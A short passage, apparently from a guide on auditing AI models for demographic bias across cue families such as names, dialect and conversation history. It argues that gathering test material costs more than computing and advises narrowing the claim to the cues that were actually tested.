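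In a bias audit across cue families, the material will probably cost more than the computing. A list of names is free, but a good dialect test needs texts by many AAVE speakers, and a conversation-history test needs hundreds of conversations from people who have agreed to share their demographics. An auditor who can't afford both can still run a careful test with names and labels and limit the claim to those cues.
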